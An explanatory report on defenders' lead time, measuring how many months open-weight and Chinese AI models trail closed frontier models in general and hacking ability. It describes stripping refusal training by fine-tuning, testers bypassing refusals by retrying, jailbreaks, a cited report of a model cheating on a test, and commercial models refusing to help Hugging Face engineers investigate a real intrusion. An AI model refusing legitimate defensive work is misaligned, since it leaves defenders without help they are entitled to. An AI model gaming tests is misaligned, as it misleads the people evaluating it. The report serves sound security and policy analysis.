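# Estimating defenders' lead time from the diffusion lag of frontier AI capabilities

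## What defenders' lead time means

Defenders' lead time is the time between when defenders can use a new AI capability and when a given class of attackers can use an adequate substitute. Most discussion of it concerns computer security. For example, a developer trains a model that finds vulnerabilities (flaws in software that weaken its security) and writes exploits (working methods of using those flaws). At first, only the developer and the people it chooses can use the model. Later, criminals and hostile states will have one about as good. In the meantime, the makers of browsers, operating systems and hospital software can use the model to find and repair flaws in their own code and get the repairs onto their users' machines. Researchers estimate lead time to learn how much of this work defenders can finish before attackers catch up.

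Developers already plan around this period. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model for hacking tasks, to a small group of organisations, including Apple and the Linux Foundation, in a partnership named Project Glasswing. In November 2026, OpenAI likewise offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first. Such limits are meant to let security specialists find and repair vulnerabilities before these abilities become widely available, as Mediafax explained in *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026). This kind of period is called a defender-first window. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) compare it to a quarantine, which gains time but does not cure anyone.

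### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to an input. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

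Both kinds usually come with safeguards against harmful use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for abuse and ban offenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that filters, monitoring and bans all require control over access. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, but requests to a downloaded copy do not, so the developer cannot filter them or ban the user.

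Refusal training is part of a model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes it. But anyone who holds a copy can remove the refusals by training the model further, which is called fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and adds that an attacker can get the model to write those examples itself. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models close to the frontier, so the paper is partly a developer's admission of a weakness in its own kind of product. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused hacking tasks from AISI's testers, they got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

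Most attackers would not have to strip an open model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can do it and publish the altered copy for everyone else. The developer of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but cannot take them back once they are public.

The contrast is less clear in practice than these definitions suggest. Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware and skill, which keeps some attackers from using them. Safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop a casual user. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and the theft of weights among the ways around closed models' protections. Safeguards can also hinder defenders. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), engineers at Hugging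 Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to investigate an intrusion into their own systems in July 2026. The commercial models they tried first refused to process the real attack commands, so they finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named the gap between frontier models and widely available ones the "adaptation buffer". She means a limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and still have time to prepare.

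Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into the models. She accepts most of their reasoning, agreeing that advanced AI could make attacks on infrastructure, or with new pathogens, much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that present defences would not reliably stop them. But she disputes that indefinite nonproliferation follows.

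Toner argues that nonproliferation aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, would become more invasive and less effective over time. A frontier target concerns whichever models are best at the time, and training those takes enormous computing clusters, which governments can find and watch. With a fixed capability, the first model to have it may be extremely expensive, but the cost of matching that model then falls steeply, until an ability that once needed a world-class cluster runs on a laptop. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

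She therefore wants governments and companies to lengthen the buffer where they reasonably can and to use it intensively. One way to lengthen it is modest delay, and she approves of the existing custom of keeping new frontier models closed for a while. The other is better forecasting, since people who see a capability coming can start to prepare sooner. On this view the buffer can start before any defender has the model, whereas defenders' lead time in the strict sense starts only when defenders can use it. Several of the cybersecurity defences she suggests need no advanced AI, such as teaching infrastructure operators what to expect and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these suggestions as a sketch.

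A year earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had made a related case for what they call societal adaptation, which means reducing the harm expected from a capability while taking its spread as given. They sort measures by the point at which each one acts. If criminals use a model to write fraudulent emails tailored to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train employees to recognise the emails (defence), or limit the damage once someone has stolen its data (remedy). The scheme is useful because it shows that defenders can use lead time for more than fixing software, which is often overlooked.

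Toner's position depends on people being able to build defences in time, which she admits is a weakness. Several threats might arrive at once. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. Where no good defence exists, preparation achieves little and delay is almost the only option. Her argument is strongest for software, because software flaws can be fixed.

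An essay from CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, argues that restriction will not keep comparable models from determined hackers. At best it will delay them, and at worst it will leave defenders worse equipped. Toner would accept that restriction only delays attackers, since delay is what she hopes to get from it. The risk to defenders is a serious objection, because early access for a dozen large firms does little for a hospital that isn't included. Commey's more precise version is that if capable attackers find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do, restriction holds back the defenders more than those attackers.

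### Why abilities spread while leading developers stay ahead

Toner's falling cost curve has an earlier and more formal treatment by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. "Compute" is the computing power that goes into training a model. Their model converts money into performance in two steps:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount a developer spends on compute, f_h gives the number of operations that amount buys, and f_a gives the performance p that those operations produce. Both f_h and f_a rise over time, because chips perform more operations per dollar and training methods improve. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

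This improvement has an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that reaching a given performance p takes less spending, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given investment i buys higher performance. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with an imaginary "Capability X", which appears once a model passes some level of performance. A large developer reaches that level first, followed by a mid-sized company with a smaller budget and, later still, an individual. By then the large developer's models are far beyond that level.

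Because of the access effect, any fixed ability that only one company has today will eventually be within reach of many, so a defensive plan that depends on the ability staying rare will work only for a limited time. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its arrival in malicious or irresponsible hands the "critical period", and they think the success of any protective measure depends on how long this period lasts.

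The performance effect helps defenders during that period and perhaps after it, because the leading developer can use a stronger model against the threats that weaker models create, for example by finding vulnerabilities before the weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues describe several limits. The advantage is large against individuals but small against states, which can train models close to the frontier. It shrinks when a task has a ceiling beyond which a better model adds nothing, although a leader with more computing power can still run more copies. Defenders may need legal permission to operate inside sensitive networks. In some fields, attack is also easier than defence. Even a very good protein-prediction model, for example, might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a worse one. For capabilities that strongly favour attackers, Pilz and colleagues think governments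 may have to restrict the spread itself, which is a larger concession to nonproliferation than Toner's modest delays.

In the game-theoretic model from *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the defender's advantage also depends on the gap between its model and the attacker's. The defender gains nothing, and can end up worse off, when both move up to a stronger model, but does better when it has the frontier model and the attacker is a generation behind. This result comes from assuming a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and not from observing real attacks. It is still a reason to expect that giving everyone better tools at once will not create a lead for defenders.

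In its simplest form, the model of Pilz and colleagues lets each actor use only the AI models it has trained itself. They later drop this assumption. If the mid-sized company publishes its weights on the day it reaches Capability X, the individual has Capability X the same day and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Lead time then depends mostly on how soon a capable developer decides to publish, or how soon somebody steals or copies a closed model, and hardly at all on how fast training gets cheaper for individuals.

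### Three lengths of time

AISI sees a practical use in measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because the gap, which it puts at a matter of months, gives defenders "preparation time". Defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards. On this account, the preparation time can continue after a closed model goes on general sale, as long as its safeguards hold, but only defenders with access benefit from it. AISI limits the claim to hacking ability and warns against extending its results to other fields.

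A gap between models is still not a measure of anyone's time to prepare. Commey insists on keeping three quantities apart.

The release-date lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open-weight or rival model that performs as well on a chosen set of tests. Most published figures are of this kind because release dates are public and researchers can run the tests. The lag does not measure who uses either model.

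The substitution time is how long a particular attacker needs to get an adequate substitute, meaning another model that is good enough for the attacker's task. Adequacy depends on the task, and Commey observes that a model may be able to find vulnerabilities but not to carry out an intrusion on its own. An attacker may have several routes to a substitute, including theft, a foreign release, access bought through intermediaries, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Whichever route succeeds first sets the substitution time. It will therefore be very different for a state agency than for a casual attacker, who may have to wait until someone publishes a model that is easy to run. Defenders' lead time against an attacker is that attacker's substitution time, counted from the moment when defenders can use the original model.

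The deployment time is how long defenders need, once they have the model, to put a working protection in place. After a flaw is found, developers have to write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the faulty update that the security firm CrowdStrike sent out in 2024, which disrupted airports, as a reminder of why careful organisations do not hurry this process. Delay is also risky during the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes.

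The release-date lag, the defender's lead time and the time the defender needs can differ widely, as an invented case shows. A developer gives a new model to a browser maker in January and puts it on general sale in March. An open-weight model matches it on the standard tests the following January, so the release-date lag is ten months. But in June a criminal group adapts a weaker open-weight model that is good enough to find flaws in browsers, so the browser maker's lead time against that group is five months. The browser maker has its fixes ready in May, and most users have installed them by July, six months after it received the model. Someone who looked only at the ten-month lag would have thought there was time to spare, but most users were exposed for a month.

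## How the lag between closed and open-weight models is measured

A release-date lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. It is difficult to decide when an open-weight model has matched a closed one. Researchers usually decide this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model is scored. Some researchers compare models on a single index that combines many benchmarks. Others take each benchmark separately and time how long open-weight models need to reach a score that a closed model has already reached. For general ability in 2026, these methods gave lags of two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from the choice of method and tests.

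### Matching models on an index

To measure the lag on an index, a researcher finds the earliest closed model that scored at least as high as the open-weight model and counts the time between their release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this rule to the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In June 2026 the best open-weight model on that index was Z.AI's GLM-5.2. The first closed model to reach its level was GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. Recorded lags range from 2.2 months, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 in April 2026, to 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024.

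This rule treats every score as exact, although a model's score depends partly on which benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows for this uncertainty in its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it compared the best closed and best open-weight models since January 2023. For each level of the index, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach it. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the remaining difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, so Epoch AI treated them as equal and recorded a lag of about 14 months.

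The average lag was 3.5 months, which Epoch AI rounds to three in its headline, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The gap varied widely over those years and closed completely for part of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

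In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it identified the best open-weight model available. It then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that open-weight model. The lag for each day is the time since that date.

To decide whether one model was significantly better than another, Epoch AI drew new sets of benchmark results at random from the real ones (bootstrap samples), recalculated the index for each set, and counted how often the open-weight model came out ahead. If it did so in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch AI considered it to have plausibly caught up. This test is lenient, since a model can come out behind in 95% of the samples and still pass. The average lag was four months, for which Epoch AI gives no interval. The best closed model was on average 8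 points ahead, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The scores in Epoch AI's table show how much the lenient test can matter. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. The best closed models had scored about 150 since GPT-5 in August 2025, and they first passed Kimi K2.6's score on 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5. Judged by scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at its release. But suppose it beats Gemini 3 Pro in 5% of the samples and does the same against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2 in December. Both would then count as matched, and the lag would be only two and a half months, measured from 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3.

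This also explains most of the apparent contradiction in the May result. Epoch AI estimates that the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the frontier takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, not four. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI uses to illustrate an 8-point gap, came out eight and a half months apart. The 8 points are a plain difference between scores, but Epoch AI gives the open-weight model the benefit of the doubt when it estimates the four-month lag. It reports that the lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

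Epoch AI does not explain the remaining difference of about a month. It may arise because the top score jumps when a developer releases a model and stays flat in between. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a lagging model will rarely have exactly the same score as an earlier frontier model, so the researcher has to match it with the next model above or below. Matching it with the model above, which came out later, makes the lag look shorter, and matching it with the model below makes it look longer. The alternative, which scaling01 prefers, is to fit smooth trend lines to both groups of models and measure the distance between the lines.

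The six-month figure is probably the better central estimate, since it relies on the scores themselves. The four-month figure is useful to a cautious defender, who wants to know how small the lag could plausibly be.

Epoch AI describes the four-month average lag as slightly longer than the three months it found in October, but the two averages are hard to compare. The October figure covers almost three years and gives each level of the index equal weight. The May figure covers five months and gives each day equal weight, so it includes the days before the next open-weight release, when the lag grows by one day every day. The index has also changed, so points in different editions are not equivalent. In the October table o3 scored about six points below GPT-5, but in the May table the difference was under three points because Epoch AI had recalculated both scores.

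### Timing each score separately

The other method sets a series of score thresholds on an individual benchmark rather than using a combined index. For each threshold, it measures the time from when a closed model first crosses it to when an open-weight model first does.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025) made an early measurement of the lag using only WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. Eleven months after the September 2024 release of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, they had still not caught up with that advance. The analysis had few data points and presented its conclusions as tentative.

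In 2026 the makers of WeirdML extended the method to 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. On most of them, they set a threshold at every five percentage points. On METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, they set the thresholds in minutes.

For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to cross several thresholds on various benchmarks. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released on 20 January 2025, crossed several of the same thresholds. The releases were 130 days apart, so each of these crossings gives a lag of 4.3 months. If the same two models cross several thresholds on one benchmark, the pair counts only once for that benchmark, because otherwise a single pair of releases could dominate the average.

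The method only works if the benchmark has tested the right models. If it never tested the open-weight model that would have crossed a threshold first, the measured lag is too long. The researchers therefore excluded thresholds where an important model was missing. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them, always to restore a data point it had rejected. About 110 data points remained.

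Open-weight models trailed closed models by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the private ones. On both, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. The two sets of benchmarks have no tests in common, so finding the same trend in both is some evidence that it is real.

These figures cover only lags that open-weight models have already closed, because a gap that is still open has no final length to record. One release can also close an old gap. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to reach a score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, that closed models had reached about ten months before. This counts as a ten-month lag, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier.

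### Errors that shorten or lengthen the measured lag

Results on public and private benchmarks most likely differ because developers train on material close to the public tests. Questions from a public benchmark can end up in the training data by accident, or a developer can keep adjusting a model until its public scores rise. Neither improves the model as much on other tasks. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder on the public ones. This would make the lag look too short on public tests and on any index that relies on them.

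CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. It put the model about eight months behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that DeepSeek's own technical report had suggested better performance than CAISI found in private testing.

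Z.AI claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Claude Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 78.0% for GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test in which a model repairs real software, with 75.3% for GLM-5.2 and 81.0% for GPT-5.5.

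CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On the Intelligence Index, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind.

Training on the test may not explain the whole difference. PortBench may also be harder than the public tests, and easy tests hide differences between models. All five models in CAISI's table scored 95% or more on the three mathematics benchmarks it used. A model six months behind will score about as well as the leading model on tests like these, even if nobody has trained on the questions.

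The lags measured on private benchmarks may also be too long. People who run these benchmarks don't want their questions to leak, so they often use hosting companies that promise not to keep any data. Some of these companies run open-weight models with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower the scores. This would make open-weight models look weaker than they are, mostly on private tests. CAISI avoided the problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running the model on its own servers, where it reproduced two of Z.AI's published results as a check. The six-month lag it found therefore can't be due to a faulty host. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.AI recommends, so even a careful tester can underrate a model by using the wrong settings.

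Some private benchmarks have been exposed to developers of closed models. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and the organisers of the ARC-AGI tests send their questions through the developers' own services when they test closed models. This exposure may have helped closed models, but not open-weight ones, cross some thresholds earlier, which would make the lag look longer.

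Scores vary a little from run to run, which also lengthens the measured lag. The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored slightly higher than it usually would. Benchmarks generally test more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky result. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect for these 17 benchmarks.

Missing models can bias the measured lag in either direction. Epoch AI notes that closed developers don't always release their most capable models, and that it can only score models with enough public results. Missing closed models make the lag look too short. This matters for estimating defenders' lead time because defenders may have the models that developers hold back for selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Missing open-weight models make the lag look too long. In October 2025, Epoch AI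 warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was because it could not yet score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax-M2. Its May 2026 table also has no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI had called the most capable Chinese model to date.

Self-reported results are a problem mainly in older data. Developers themselves reported about 70% of the scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most of those on MMLU, a general knowledge test. An inflated score makes a model appear to reach a capability level earlier than it did, so the measured lag is too long if closed models' scores are inflated more and too short if open-weight models' scores are. The cases of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that accepting open-weight developers' claims without checking them makes the measured lag too short.

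Together, these errors make the public-test figure of four to six months look too low and leave the private-test figure of eight to ten months uncertain, possibly somewhat too high. CAISI's results of six and eight months, which mix public and private tests, lie in between. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, reported in September 2026 that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a benchmark of visual reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. Developers are less likely to have prepared for this test.

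The lag is probably longer on real work than on any benchmark. Developers train on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and those are also the easiest tasks to turn into a benchmark, so even a private benchmark may resemble the training material. The large closed developers probably also have more varied data and more business customers who report failures in practice. WeirdML's makers propose this explanation but call it speculation, and the benchmark data cannot confirm it. Even if it is right, a longer lag on real work gives defenders no extra time against an attacker whose task doesn't require a frontier model.

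### How far Chinese developers trail American ones

Since 2023, every model at the top of the ECI has come from a US developer. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed them by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's 2026 results for two Chinese models are close to that average, at eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and six for GLM-5.2. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in hacking ability.

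Press reports are much less consistent. In October 2026, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which the best Chinese models were 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's best score was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported Intelligence Index scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on the index, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, a difference of 28%.

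Converting either percentage into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the top score on that test is rising. As the best models approach the maximum score, the difference in scores shrinks even if the trailing model is still just as many months behind. Scores on the Intelligence Index are also hard to compare over time because Artificial Analysis changed its method in the autumn. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, more than the stronger Chinese models scored in November.

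Tom's Hardware expects the lag to grow. It starts from Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind in September 2026, and reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could reach nine months because of tighter controls on renting advanced chips and better protection against distillation. This is the latest estimate, but it is a trade press forecast that depends on those controls and protections working. The measurements from 2026 support a lag of about six to eight months.

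In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind. She argues that Americans still describe China as catching up because they are thinking of its other strengths, such as electricity supply and the number of engineers, which do little to improve the best models in the near term. Her question is whether the United States has enough of a lead to slow down, so the lag she discusses is China's, not that of open-weight models.

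The lag of open-weight models is easy to confuse with the lag of Chinese models, since Chinese companies have made most of the leading open-weight models since 2025. But Epoch AI's average lags were seven months for Chinese models and about three for open-weight models over almost the same period. Much of the difference seems to come from the earlier years, when developers outside China released some of the best open-weight models, including Llama 3.1-405B. WeirdML's analysis, repeated with only Chinese open-weight models, gave nearly the same results from July 2024 onwards and a notably longer lag before that.

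The two measures also count different models. The Chinese average includes closed models such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the open-weight average includes American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing its weights, the open-weight lag would start to grow, but China's lag would stay the same.

Defenders can use the open-weight lag to estimate when most criminals will gain a capability, although criminals who cannot run the largest models have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, a longer delay than the three months it found for the best open-weight models that autumn.

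China's lag matters for the Chinese state and for companies that work with it. A developer has a model before releasing it, and a government that cooperates with the developer could use the model during that time. The lag measured from release dates would then overstate how long that government has to wait.

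## Measured lags in hacking ability

General benchmarks are a poor guide to hacking ability, because a model can be good at ordinary programming and still fail to break into systems. Several organisations have therefore tested open-weight models on hacking alone. Most of their 2026 estimates of the lag fall between four and seven months, but the lag depends on the task. Epoch AI explains in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Breaking into a company's network also takes a long series of steps in the right order.

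### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI published its first measurement of the lag in July 2026. The measurement used 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and eight need an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

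GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The token limit doesn't seem to explain the result. When AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

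AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, begins with the model already inside the network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models for hacking.

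AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The network has no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so none of these results show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made little effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, for example by tuning its setup to them, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. That would make the measured lag too long.

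CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2 in the same month. It combined results from several hacking benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind in hacking. CAISI had put it six months behind in overall ability. One likely reason for the difference is that GLM-5.2 was unusually good at coding for an open-weight model.

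A four-month lag can still leave a large difference in ability if closed models improved quickly during that time. In CAISI's evaluation on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

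Epoch AI estimated the size of the larger jump with a separate index for hacking. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend that closed models had followed since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models kept trailing that trend by five months, they would match Mythos Preview about 12 months after its release.

### Building exploits

ExploitBench was an early test of whether it would take that long. It contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Its score is the share it achieves of 16 capabilities, which range from running the flawed code and causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they choose. A model can therefore earn a respectable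 score without building a complete exploit.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives 32% to Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and 24% to GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading US models achieved it on 20 on average. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models, though it finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs.

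The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned from Claude's outputs by distillation, in which case Anthropic's filters would have kept most advanced hacking out of its training data.

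Z.ai made much stronger claims for GLM-5.3 in August. Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards because it considered the model so good at hacking. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's, and 84.5% on another benchmark, CyberGym, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

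The CyberGym result is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up, because a 0.7-point lead means very little on this test. The model gets a description of a known vulnerability and must exploit it to crash the program. Epoch AI had already judged in June that the best models were close to the maximum score. About 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the vulnerability, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must exploit only the one described.

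Outside testing supports the ExploitBench claim better. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published in September, reports Anthropic's tests of the model. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*), a difference small enough to be chance. Z.ai's 54.4% is also close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although the two may not have run the test in the same way. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on 7 April, so on this benchmark an open-weight model caught up in less than five months, not 12.

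Z.ai was advertising GLM-5.3, and Anthropic was warning that a rival had released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, so neither company had an obvious reason to play down the model's abilities. Fasano and colleagues' harder test is a useful check because GLM-5.3 did poorly on it, taking full control of a program in only 4 of 100 tasks, though GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed all of them. CAISI has no stake in either company's sales, and its September assessment called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

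Z.ai also reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, which it found with researchers from two universities and several security companies. These totals can't measure a lag, because they depend on how much people spend on the search. Epoch AI makes the same point about the surge in reported vulnerabilities after Project Glasswing began, when defenders had up to $100 million in credits to spend on Anthropic's models. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

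### Harder networks and combined scores

GLM-5.3's advantage in exploit building carried over only partly to long attacks. In October 2026 the security company Irregular ran it through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose its own route, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when one failed. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

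Developers reported that Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of all runs on earlier versions of this benchmark, and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23% of runs, even if it succeeded every time in the three scenarios it completed. It therefore probably remained behind Mythos Preview. The newest closed models were much further ahead. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reported that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all 12, though in separate tests that were not identical.

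Epoch AI's hacking index combines exploit building, long attacks and other skills. The October estimate that GLM-5.3 lags closed models by six to seven months comes from this index (Lee and Barry, 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*). Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives roughly February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. This looks inconsistent with the findings of AISI and CAISI, which had already matched the older GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6.

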